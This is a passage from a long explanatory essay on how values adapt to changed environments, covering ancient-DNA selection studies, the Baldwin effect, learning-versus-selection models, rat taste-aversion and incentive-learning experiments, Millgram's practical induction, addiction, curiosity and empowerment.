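Ancient DNA provides much broader evidence. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, compared the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East with that of 6,438 modern ones. They tested whether each of 9.7 million gene variants had become steadily more or less common in a way that ancestry and chance could not explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted. Earlier studies had claimed 38 such places outside a group of immune genes, but only 18 of those passed the new test.

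Most of the changes were far slower than in the 5 per cent example. The median selection coefficient was 0.86 per cent, and because Akbari and colleagues measure time in units of two generations, this adds only 0.0043 to the log-odds in each generation of 29 years. At that rate, a variant would rise in frequency from 10 to about 33 per cent in 10,000 years, and would take about 62,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent. A few changes were much faster. One variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease, and presumably protected people from some infection, went from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years.

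Selection sometimes reversed before a variant had spread to everyone. One variant, which makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose to a frequency of about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent, perhaps because different diseases became common.

Few of the clearest cases of selection involve motivation. Strongly selected variants affected blood, immunity and inflammation several times as often as comparable variants did, but the researchers found no such excess for psychiatric or behavioural traits. The nearest thing to a changed value is a variant of the gene *ADH1B* that lowers the risk of alcoholism. Carriers turn alcohol into a toxic by-product more quickly, which probably protects them by making drinking unpleasant. If so, selection changed an evaluative signal, how drinking feels, by changing how the body processes alcohol.

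Selection on many genes at once may have affected behaviour more. For each trait, Akbari and colleagues combined the genetic variants that predict it in people today into a score, then tracked that score over 10,000 years. The score for body fat fell by about 1.0 standard deviation and those for schizophrenia and smoking by about 0.7, while the score for years of schooling rose by about 0.6. The scores don't identify which traits selection favoured. Nobody in ancient Europe smoked tobacco, so selection must have acted on the variants that now predict smoking for some other reason.

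The body-fat result is the most relevant to inherited appetites, since some of the variants that affect weight do so by affecting hunger. It fits the idea that storing fat helped foragers survive shortages but became a disadvantage once people began producing food. However, the score doesn't separate effects on hunger from effects on how the body stores fat.

Studies of fast evolution also cover populations outside Europe. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from Europe, Africa, the Americas, and East and South Asia, and found 31 clear signals of selection. But a population that adapts quickly can also quickly become ill-suited to its environment again. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* describes the hypothesis that asthma arises when people whose genes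 suit a world full of infections grow up in clean surroundings.

### The uncertain futures problem

Genes carry information about the past, but the organism has to live in a future that may be different. The British psychologist Henry Plotkin called this the uncertain futures problem. A child conceived today may still be making decisions in eighty years.

*A multiple-level model of evolution and its implications for sociobiology* (Plotkin and Odling-Smee, 2010; first published in 1981) rejected the assumption that evolution consists only of the selection of genes. In this account, selection on genes has produced other processes that keep up with faster changes. Learning adjusts an individual's behaviour within its lifetime, and culture lets others use what that individual has learned.

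In Robson and Robalino's example, a forager inherits its tastes and learns where to look for food. If searching is slow or dangerous, the forager may do better to follow a neighbour that has already found food.

*How learning can change the course of evolution* reports a similar pattern in simulations. Selection adapted the population when conditions changed slowly. When conditions changed too fast for selection to keep up, individuals adjusted their behaviour by learning, and selection made that learning more efficient.

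Culture can change values as well as skills. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* cites grouse that learn from one another which mates to prefer, but adds that stable traditions can also hinder adaptation. Copying is also of limited use when change is very fast, because the copied information is already out of date, as *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* points out.

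### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also help selection. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested how a response that individuals learn could become one that their descendants inherit, even though the lesson itself doesn't enter the genes. If individuals who learn the response sooner have more offspring, the genes that helped them learn it will spread, and later generations will need less and less experience to acquire it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

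Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) showed how strong the effect could be. Each simulated organism had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene could be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (learning sets it). Only one arrangement of the 20 connections improved fitness, and getting 19 of them right was no better than getting none.

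Without learning, the right arrangement is almost impossible to find. There are 2²⁰ arrangements, just over a million, and no organism benefits from being nearly right. In the simulation, organisms with ? genes tried random settings for the connections those genes controlled, up to 1,000 times in a life, and kept the right arrangement if they found it. The sooner they found it, the more offspring they were likely to have.

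An organism with ten correct genes and ten ?s has one chance in 1,024 of finding the right arrangement on each try, and so about a 62 per cent chance of finding it at some point in its life. With 15 correct genes and five ?s, it needs 32 tries on average. Each additional correct gene now helps, so selection can favour it. As Houghton explains in a commentary on the simulation, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The population found the right arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but never found it without learning.

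Selection didn't replace learning completely. An organism with two ?s, the settings left to learning, needs only four tries on average to get them right, so inheriting those settings would save it very few tries.

Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that the simulation assumes the organism can recognise the right arrangement when it finds it. This ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They add that some traits organisms now inherit may once have been goals their ancestors pursued. A liking for company, for instance, might have begun with individuals learning to seek company because it kept them safe.

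### When learned responses become inherited

Selection may instead improve the ability to learn. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026) models the choice with a task that has several steps, such as cracking a nut. An animal that completes the task gains a benefit *B*, and it learns each step that it doesn't inherit with probability *q*. If *k* other steps still need learning, a gene variant that makes one more step innate spreads when

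*Bq*ᵏ(1 − *q*) + *l* > *g*,

where *l* is the cost of learning the step and *g* is the cost of inheriting it. The left side adds the gain in reliability to the saving on learning.

Suppose *B* is 1, *k* is 4 and *g* is 0.05. For a poor learner with *q* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.01, the left side is about 0.09, so the variant spreads. For an excellent learner with *q* = 0.99 and *l* = 0.02, it is about 0.03, so the step stays learned. Selection therefore tends to build in steps that are hard or burdensome to learn, especially if they are useful in many tasks. As with inherited tastes, this happens only if the conditions last.

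Most of the evidence for the Baldwin effect comes from models like these. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, found very little direct evidence of it in behaviour but describe one good experiment with fruit flies. Researchers let female flies discover that one flavour, such as orange, came with bitter quinine while another, such as pineapple, was safe. They then removed the quinine and bred only from eggs that the flies laid on the safe flavour. After 45 generations, the flies learned to associate flavours with quinine faster than before, even with tomato and apple, which were new to them. That many generations takes less than two years in flies but more than a thousand in humans.

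In a related experiment, some fly populations lived where colour reliably signalled quinine and flavour did not. After 40 generations, these flies learned about colours but not flavours. Heyes and colleagues argue that in such cases selection changes perception, attention and motivation, and leaves the central mechanisms of learning largely unchanged. The fly experiments can't settle this, because the flies would behave the same whether they noticed colours more or had become better at linking colours with quinine. Studies of rats give the argument some support. If the argument is right, what an animal cares about is among the things selection is most likely to change in such cases.

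In a computer experiment, selection made neural networks learn a task faster without making them better at it before training. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, selected networks by how well they did after training, but passed on only their settings from before it. After 4,000 generations, the networks needed 148 rounds of training to learn a classification task, compared with 1,597 for networks without this history. The journal eLife's published assessment calls the evidence incomplete.

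Learning can also slow genetic change. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* explains that flexible behaviour can protect individuals from the effects of harmful genes, so selection no longer removes those genes and they accumulate. A population may then come to depend on learning to make up for them.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

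In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, posted in November 2026, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao compare how fast a population recovers from a sudden change with and without learning. Their model is abstract, but birds that nest on either high or low ground can illustrate it. In a wet year only the high nests survive, and in a dry year only the low ones do. If the chance of a wet year is *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members nests high. A lineage that nested only on high ground would die out in the first dry year.

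If a share *f* nests high instead, the lineage loses

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

of its logarithmic growth rate in each generation. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret, and they measure adaptation by how fast it shrinks. The population can adapt in three ways:

- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and better-adapted lineages gradually make up more of the population.
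- In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fixed share λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes the improvement on. Genes don't normally transmit learned behaviour, but teaching can.
- In agent-directed evolution, the lineage also tries out variants of its behaviour before learning. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum share ρ, and an outside evaluator picks the best. The lineage can choose how many variants to try.

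Agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, provided that

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new conditions. Learning has to close the gap faster than selection could spread the better lineage. If it doesn't, the Lamarckian population can be slower than the Darwinian one in the long run.

In the numerical example, the chance of a wet year rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The old behaviour, in which 40 per cent of birds nest high, now has a growth regret of 0.081, so its lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Learning must therefore close at least 7.8 per cent of the gap each generation, and Lo and Zhao set this rate, λ, at 10 per cent. One bird in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour. Each variant closes at most half of the gap.

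The table gives the average number of generations the population needed, over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Growth regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

At 25 years a generation, removing 99 per cent of the regret takes about 3,600 years by selection alone, 550 with inherited learning and 155 with a single variant. At one step per generation, even the fastest process would be too slow for one person, but people can try several ways of living within a lifetime.

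Most of the Darwinian delay arises because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare and takes about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations to become common. The learning population doesn't depend on that lineage becoming common, because its ordinary members improve. If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

### A cue that reverses its meaning

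Selection can do better when it works on a large, varied population with short generations. Shkolnikov (2026) simulated this in *Artificial Id* as part of a proposal to give AI agents an internal drive. Bodies moved around a virtual Petri dish, each steered by a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers. Controllers near food lasted longer. When one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over its body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food.

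The populations nevertheless evolved to follow a signal that showed the direction of the food, and spent between 68 and 86 per cent of their time near it. After 50 lifetimes, Shkolnikov reversed the signal, so that food on the left appeared to be on the right. Populations that could no longer evolve kept following the signal and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Populations that could still evolve reversed their response and recovered within the remaining 50 lifetimes. In all three runs, these evolving populations spent more than 40.5 per cent of their time near food, the most that a constant push could achieve without sensing anything.

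In another test, Shkolnikov moved the food to a source that had been empty. In the three runs, the evolving populations spent 80, 54 and 72 per cent of their time near it, compared with 43, 17 and 20 per cent for populations that had stopped evolving. Three runs are too few to show how well the method works in general, but the recovery from the reversed signal is clear.

The population recovered because controllers that followed the old cue expired sooner and mutated copies of other controllers replaced them. No individual controller learned anything. Fifty human generations would take 1,250 years, and during that time people who kept the old response would be harmed by it.

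### Who judges success

These models make adaptation easier by building in a reliable test of success. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms recognise the right arrangement at once. *Not so Basic Instinct* assumes that what rewards an animal also raises its fitness. Lo and Zhao's evaluator always picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and every variant and every lesson moves in the right direction. In the Petri dish, the test is survival, which requires no knowledge of the right answer but favours any behaviour that is enough to survive. In an early version of the experiment, the controllers didn't learn to steer by their sensors, because a constant backward push kept the body close enough to the food.

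Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator is wrong. The lineage then approaches the wrong behaviour as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Suppose the chance of a wet year is 0.60 but the evaluator and the lessons both aim at 0.50. The lineage soon settles at 0.50 and from then on loses about 2 per cent of its growth in every generation, although it has succeeded by the evaluator's measure.

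Selection can still correct the population, because birds with the right behaviour leave more offspring. But their advantage is now a quarter of what it was against birds with the old behaviour. If they start as one bird in 10,000, they need roughly 460 generations to become common, instead of 114. Learning that partly corrects the behaviour can therefore delay its full correction by selection.

A person who learns from outdated feelings of pleasure and discomfort is in a similar position, and selection is too slow to correct those feelings within their lifetime. It would also change them only in ways that lead to more descendants. A new way of life that made someone happier but left them with fewer children would count as a failure in all of these models.

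## Learning new values from one's own experience

Natural selection needs many generations to replace a value, but a single animal can acquire a new one in an afternoon. A rat that falls ill after eating sugar may come to find the taste disgusting and stop wanting it. This differs from learning how to get something the animal already likes, as when a rat learns that there is sugar behind the left-hand door. Robson's forager never acquires new values, because its utilities are fixed.

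### Learning to dislike a taste

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water to drink. Each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats were then made ill with X-rays or a mild poison, and others received electric shocks. Later the researchers tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank plain water as usual when it came with the flash and click. The rats that had been shocked avoided the plain water with the flash and click but drank the flavoured water.

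Rats readily connect illness with tastes, and shocks with sights and sounds. Garcia and his colleagues also found that rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness began an hour or so after they drank. In most other kinds of learning, the consequence has to follow much sooner.

A rat that avoids a taste may have come to dislike it, or may still like it but expect trouble. Only the first is a change in the rat's values. In 1983 Marcia Pelchat and colleagues distinguished the two by watching how rats reacted to a sweet drink. Rats that had been ill after the drink gaped when they tasted it again, as rats do when they taste bitter quinine. Rats that had received shocks after the same drink also avoided it, but they didn't gape. The shocked rats seem to have learned that the drink was dangerous, while the sick rats had come to dislike the taste itself.

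Inherited habits help rats learn which foods make them ill. Al-Shawaf explains in *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy* that rats are wary of new foods and eat only a little the first time they try one. They don't try two new foods in the same meal, and they wait a long time before eating again. If a rat then falls ill, only one food is likely to be responsible.

### Clicks, tokens and money

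An animal can also come to want something because it has often accompanied something the animal already wanted. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner let rats hear a click each time food arrived, and they then learned to press a lever that produced only the click. Psychologists call the click a conditioned reinforcer. Around the same time, John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a machine that dispensed grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to earn tokens, even when they had to wait before spending them.

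If the click never again comes with food, the rats eventually stop pressing. But a cue can keep its value after the food loses its own. In 2005 John Parkinson and colleagues paired a cue with food and then put rats off the food by making them ill. The rats still learned a new action that produced only the cue. Similarly, someone may go on wanting money after losing interest in everything they used to buy with it.

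Conditioned reinforcement can attach value to things no ancestor encountered, such as banknotes. But it only passes on value from something the animal already wanted, so it can't show that the original want has become outdated.

### Tasting a food while hungry

Animals sometimes have to find out how good a familiar food is in a new state, such as hunger. In an experiment reported in 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for food, then made them hungry and gave them the lever again. No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn the food's value from it. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry, away from the lever. Otherwise they pressed about as often as rats that weren't hungry.

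Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this incentive learning. The rats were hungry and knew that the lever produced the food, but they hadn't yet learned that this food was especially good to eat when hungry. Dickinson gives a human example from a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, drank too much red wine and was sick. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

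Rats behave similarly. Balleine and Dickinson let rats earn a food by pressing a lever, then made them ill right afterward. The rats kept pressing for the food until they had tasted it again. In a later experiment, an anti-nausea drug given when the rats tasted the food again made it lose less of its value to them. The rats apparently had to feel some nausea from the food before they stopped working for it.

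An animal may pursue a goal whose value has changed because it hasn't experienced the outcome since the change. Someone who loved crowded parties at 20 may keep organising them at 40, not realising they no longer enjoy them until they pay attention to how they feel at one.

### The salt lever

In one well-known experiment, rats changed what they wanted without tasting anything. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) put a metal lever into a rat's cage just before squirting extremely salty water into its mouth. A different lever came before sugar water. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and shrink away from the salt lever. The researchers then injected them with drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever, although salt had never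 tasted good to them.

This is consistent with the experiments on incentive learning, because the rats were doing something different. Balleine's rats pressed a lever to get food, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a lever and doing so had no effect. Being drawn to a cue and working for a goal seem to depend on partly separate processes, and only working for the goal required the rats to taste the food again.

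The result shows that an inherited system can assign a new value at once, without trial and error. But a shortage of salt is an old problem for plant-eating and omnivorous mammals, so natural selection had many chances to produce a response to it. A rat is unlikely to have an inherited response to a need that none of its ancestors had.

### Piltdown Man and the serial hyperspecializer

People often have to decide whether to want things that no ancestor could have wanted, such as a career in accounting. The American philosopher Elijah Millgram has developed a detailed account of how they can do this, mainly in *Practical Induction* (1997), *Ethics Done Right* (2005) and *The Great Endarkenment* (2015).

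Millgram opposes instrumentalism, the view that reasoning about what to do only finds means to ends a person already has. According to a review of *Ethics Done Right*, instrumentalists think brute psychological facts determine those ends. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says that instrumentalism would suit a migrating bird. Winter comes every year, so the bird can inherit a desire to fly south that the season triggers, and it never needs to ask whether flying south is worthwhile.

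His alternative begins with a comparison between species. Weedy species move from one niche to another, while specialised ones fit a single niche very closely. According to the abstract of *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (2009), humans are both, because they adapt to each niche by changing their goals and priorities instead of their bodies. For humans, a niche can be an occupation as well as a habitat.

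To show what this requires, Millgram imagines a simpler species, which he calls Piltdown Man after the hoax fossil. A Piltdown Man can take up one of many ways of life when he is young, but he loads a single set of goals and keeps it until he dies. If he grows up among weavers, he will want what weavers want even after the last mill has closed. His children may do better, since they can load a different set, but someone or something must have prepared that set in advance.

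Millgram calls human beings serial hyperspecializers, meaning that they specialise very narrowly and can change specialisation during their lives. *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, by Lumsden and Ulatowski, quotes his example from *The Great Endarkenment* of a real person who began as a dancer, then worked for an architecture firm and an IT department, and became vice-president of a bank. Natural selection can't have supplied this person with a banker's goals, because there were no banks when human motivation evolved. People have to work out what is worth caring about in each new activity, and Millgram argues that they do so by learning from experience.

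The new niche may also be an old place that has changed. Lumsden and Ulatowski describe another of Millgram's examples, a Jewish philosopher in Germany in the 1930s. He had always followed his old supervisor's advice, ignored wild rumours and kept politics out of his career decisions. These policies were sensible until the Nazis took power, when he had to abandon them to survive.

### Pleasure as evidence

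A creature in a new niche can't judge how it is doing by the standards of that niche, because it hasn't learned them yet. It needs some signal that works without them. Millgram thinks pleasure and displeasure are that signal.

In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), Millgram argued that pleasure is evidence about what is worth pursuing. He compared it with conviction, the feeling of being sure. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees milk feels convinced that the milk is there. They weren't looking for that feeling, and it can be mistaken, but it guides them towards the truth. Similarly, someone who enjoys a new activity finds it desirable as they do it, though pleasure is usually not what they are pursuing. Millgram has in mind the sense that things are going well and difficulties are manageable, more than any particular bodily sensation.

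In *Ethics Done Right* he adds that pleasure and displeasure respond mainly to changes in how well life is going. Suppose someone's life scores 3 in an old job, rises to 4, 5 and 6 over the first three months of a new one, and then stays at 6. Their pleasure would be +1 in each of those months and 0 afterwards, even though their life is now twice as good. This can disappoint people, but it is useful during exploration, because they can detect an improvement without knowing how good a life could be.

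Once someone has reached 6, every small step away from it feels bad, even if two hard years of training would take them to 9. If they followed the signal step by step, they would never begin the training.

The evidence that such feelings fade is mixed. In 2004 Richard Lucas and colleagues analysed fifteen years of surveys of more than 24,000 people in Germany. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives, and on average their satisfaction had not fully recovered years later, even after they found work. Life satisfaction is a considered judgement, so it may behave differently from pleasure. Still, the result suggests that people respond to how good their situation is as well as to whether it is improving.

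In Millgram's account, interest and boredom instead direct attention while a person explores, before there is much success or failure to feel. In-Mind's *Bug or feature?* describes boredom as arising when people are wasting their resources and prompting them to change. But boredom is better at making people stop what they are doing than at directing them to what they should do next. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button they could press to give themselves an electric shock. All of them had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

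### A waitress who stopped waiting tables

Millgram calls the next step practical induction. A person starts with particular judgements that something was worth doing, or wasn't, and draws from them a general judgement that can guide later choices. Ordinary induction works the same way with beliefs, as when someone concludes from observed cases that all the local buses run late.

*Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* describes a woman, Pat, who worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and lost the job. Each job was shorter than the last. She became unable to pay her rent or run errands, and she cried all the time. It took her a long while to notice that some parts of her life went well and easily, while waitressing never did. On the first day of another waitressing job, she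 quit before taking an order. She went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings.

Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. At this restaurant, and the last one, and the one before, she was miserable and did the work badly.
2. Other things she did during the same period went well.
3. The restaurants and bosses differed, but she was waiting tables in all of them.
4. Waiting tables is therefore a bad thing for her to do, and she should stop.

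The repeated jobs made the evidence unusually good. If Pat had left her first restaurant, moved to another city and ended a relationship in the same month, she couldn't have told which change had helped. Rats avoid this problem by trying one new food at a time. Other explanations are still possible, though. Pat may have been depressed for some unrelated reason, which might have made any demanding job seem unbearable.

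In the interview, Millgram recommends a quicker way to learn. Someone with a large ambition can first try the parts that are most likely to disappoint them. A student who dreams of being a surgeon, for example, could find out how she copes with long shifts and the sight of blood before starting ten years of training.

### Whether people like Pat acquire new ends

Millgram also gives the example of Michelle, who looked after office plants. She revived a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, at first only because replacing it would have been expensive. She found the work thrilling and decided that her next job should also involve caring for living things.

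An instrumentalist can say that Michelle acquired no new end. On this view, she had always wanted enjoyment, learned by ordinary induction that reviving plants brings it, and chose to revive them as a means to it. Millgram replies that this misdescribes her, because she wants the trees to live. If she cared only about the pleasure, she wouldn't really care about the trees. He adds that a person who seeks pleasure without asking whether it indicates anything worthwhile is like someone who seeks persuasive salesmen to feel convinced.

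*Practical Induction* further replies that a person can combine a prediction with an existing desire only if the desire matches the prediction, and that in a completely new activity there may be no such desire. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, isn't certain that this answers the instrumentalist. The doubt is reasonable, because the desire to enjoy oneself is general enough to match a prediction about any activity. The reply therefore depends on Millgram's separate argument that pleasure is not what people ultimately want.

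The disagreement matters most when pleasure is misleading. A drug that produced pleasure safely and forever would be a complete success if pleasure is the goal, but if pleasure is evidence that life is going well, the drug would only produce false evidence.

### How often people change

Pat and the bank vice-president may be exceptional. Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, suspects that most people never substantially change their specialisation. Programmers who become managers usually manage other programmers, academics have strong incentives to stay in their field, and many coal miners have resisted retraining. She acknowledges that good data are hard to find, since most statistics count changes of job, not occupation. Lumsden and Ulatowski likewise think that many people are closer to Piltdown Man than we would like to believe, citing the chess champion Bobby Fischer,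 who never seemed able to use his intelligence successfully in any other field.

These are good objections to calling serial hyperspecialization typical of humans, and Millgram himself describes the picture as idealised. But they weaken his account of learning less. A miner who stays in the valley after the pit closes still faces a new way of life, as does anyone who becomes a parent, emigrates or retires. Such people have to find out what is worth doing now, even if they never take up a second profession.

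There is also some evidence that people change too little. The economist Steven Levitt invited undecided people to let a virtual coin toss help them make a decision, and published the results in 2021. Those whose coin favoured a change, such as leaving a job, were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose coin favoured staying put. The participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and many didn't complete the later surveys. But the coin toss was random, which makes this better evidence than comparing people who quit with people who don't.

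### The teaching signals are inherited too

Pat learned from misery and Michelle from excitement, and both had inherited the capacity for these feelings. If natural selection adapted the feelings to ancestral conditions, people may learn the wrong values from them when conditions change. This is the most serious objection to relying on experience, because it applies no matter how carefully a person reasons.

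Taste aversion shows how learning from experience can mislead when conditions change. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that made them sick. When later given a choice, about a fifth of them ate that ice cream, compared with at least two thirds of the children in the comparison groups. The ice cream was harmless, but the children learned by a rule that fitted most of history, when someone who felt sick had probably eaten something bad.

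The body's signals can also be ambiguous. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, points out that artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond to how much sodium is already in the body as well as how much is in the food. He concludes that the philosopher Kim Sterelny was too optimistic in treating internal signals as generally reliable.

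Addictive drugs are the hardest case. Many of them raise the level of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when something turns out better than expected. In a standard model of learning, an animal expects an outcome to have value *V*, receives a reward *r*, and is surprised by

δ = *r* − *V*.

The animal then raises its estimate, *V*, by a fraction of the surprise, δ. If a food is worth 10 and the fraction is 0.1, *V* rises from 0 to 1 after the first meal, to 1.9 after the second, and eventually almost to 10. By then δ is almost zero, so the estimate barely changes.

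In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that a drug directly adds an amount *D* to the surprise, and that no expectation can cancel it, so δ never falls below *D*. If *D* is 2, every dose raises the drug's learned value by at least 0.2, and after enough doses the animal will value the drug above food, water or anything else. Redish's model may be too simple. It implies that rats should keep learning about any new cue that comes with cocaine, even when another cue already predicts the drug. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that they don't. But some learning from drugs clearly goes wrong, since people give up jobs, families and health for them.

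In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram mentions the drug addict as a familiar case in which pleasure doesn't match desirability. He answers that eyesight is fallible too, which magicians and pickpockets rely on, yet nobody concludes that we should stop using our eyes. This is a good answer to the complaint that pleasure sometimes misleads, but a weaker one to the complaint that it misleads systematically in modern conditions. People can discover a visual illusion by touching or measuring the object, so Millgram needs a comparable way to check pleasure.

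### Signals general enough to travel

One possible answer is that the most important signals don't refer to anything specific to the old niche. A taste for sugar is tied to one kind of food, but people can feel competent, frustrated or disappointed at almost anything. A programmer who finally gets her code to work may feel much as an ancestor did when a stone blade came out right. If these feelings respond to success and failure in general, they should work in occupations that didn't exist when the feelings evolved.

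This is plausible for activities that give accurate feedback. A carpenter whose joints don't fit will be frustrated for a good reason, and she can see at once when she improves. But a general signal still responds to particular cues, and a new environment can produce those cues without the success. In 2009 Luke Clark and colleagues studied people playing a simplified slot machine. When players had chosen the winning symbol themselves, near-misses made them more eager to continue than complete misses did, although they found near-misses less pleasant. A near-miss is a sign of progress for someone learning to throw a spear, but it doesn't help a slot machine player predict the next turn.

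General signals also respond poorly to effects that come much later. A smoker enjoys thousands of cigarettes before the first symptom, so almost everything he feels until then encourages him to keep smoking.

### Training the signals and checking them against one another

People can also change their evaluative signals. Most adults who love coffee disliked it at first, and a music student learns to wince at a wrong note that she once couldn't hear. Railton's lawyer likewise learned from years in court to feel when she was losing the jury. Training can therefore fit a signal to a new way of life. But somebody or something has to determine what counts as improvement, because training can also produce signals that guide badly, such as a gambler's excitement at the sound of a slot machine.

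An animal can check one signal against another without a good teacher. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues showed how this can work, using mice that couldn't taste sweetness. At first the mice showed no preference between sugar water and plain water. After some experience drinking each from its own spout, they came to prefer the spout that had provided sugar. They didn't develop such a preference for a sweetener without calories, so they had evidently learned from some effect of the sugar after they swallowed it. An ordinary mouse could use this second signal to learn that a sweet drink hadn't provided the energy its taste predicted.

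How much a check like this helps depends on whether the two signals tend to be wrong about the same activities. Suppose each is wrong about one new activity in five. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in 25, so people who acted only when the two agreed would seldom be misled. If a single cause produces both errors, both are wrong one time in five, and their agreement adds nothing. The mouse can use its tongue and gut together to detect a calorie-free sweetener, but not to learn that it would be better off with less sugar when food is unlimited, because both evolved when energy was scarce.

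Addiction shows both the value and the limits of checking one's desires against experience. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that drugs strengthen "wanting" more than "liking", so that an addicted person may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. A person who notices this has good evidence that the craving is misleading. Lost sleep, lost friends and fear are further evidence. Many people give up drugs for such reasons, but others understand the evidence and still can't stop.

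In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram makes the stronger claim that when people realise a pleasure isn't responding to anything desirable, it becomes hollow and soon stops being a pleasure. This does happen, for example when someone learns that a friend's compliments were insincere. But millions of smokers know what cigarettes do and still enjoy them. Checking can tell people which feelings to distrust, but it often won't make those feelings go away.

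### Curiosity and empowerment

Some drives may be worth having in any niche. Curiosity is a likely one, since knowledge of one's surroundings is useful almost everywhere. Machine learning researchers have tried to define it precisely. A program rewarded for every event it fails to predict explores widely, but it may get stuck watching random static on a television, which it can never learn to predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the reward should depend on how fast predictions are improving. The program then stops being rewarded for watching static, because its predictions don't improve, or a blank wall, because it has nothing left to learn.

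This version of curiosity resembles Millgram's interest and boredom, and it directs effort to what an agent can learn. But it doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from useless knowledge, so someone could spend a lifetime making steady progress at predicting the order in which the neighbours switch off their lights.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv (2005) suggested another general drive, which they called empowerment. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent with sensors and a way to act, without a separate list of goals for each one. An agent's empowerment is the maximum amount of information that its actions can carry about its later states, as its own sensors detect them. If *A* is what the agent does and *S*′ is what it later senses, empowerment is

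max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *p*(*a*) is the probability with which it chooses each action, and *I* measures in bits how much one could learn about *A* by observing *S*′.

When the result of each action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile north, south, east or west, and can sense which tile it is on.

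| Where the robot is | Tiles it can be on after one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

Empowerment depends on control as well as variety. A person with two buttons that always work, one for light and one for darkness, has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button has the opposite effect one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whichever button is pressed, empowerment is zero, even though the room keeps changing.

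An agent that seeks empowerment will tend to avoid traps, injury and death, because they all reduce what it can do. It will also value tools. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' simulations, an agent had more empowerment near a box it could push than near one it couldn't. These tendencies don't depend on which foods are available or which animals are dangerous, so the drive could remain useful after a change of niche better than a taste for a particular food or a fear of a particular animal.

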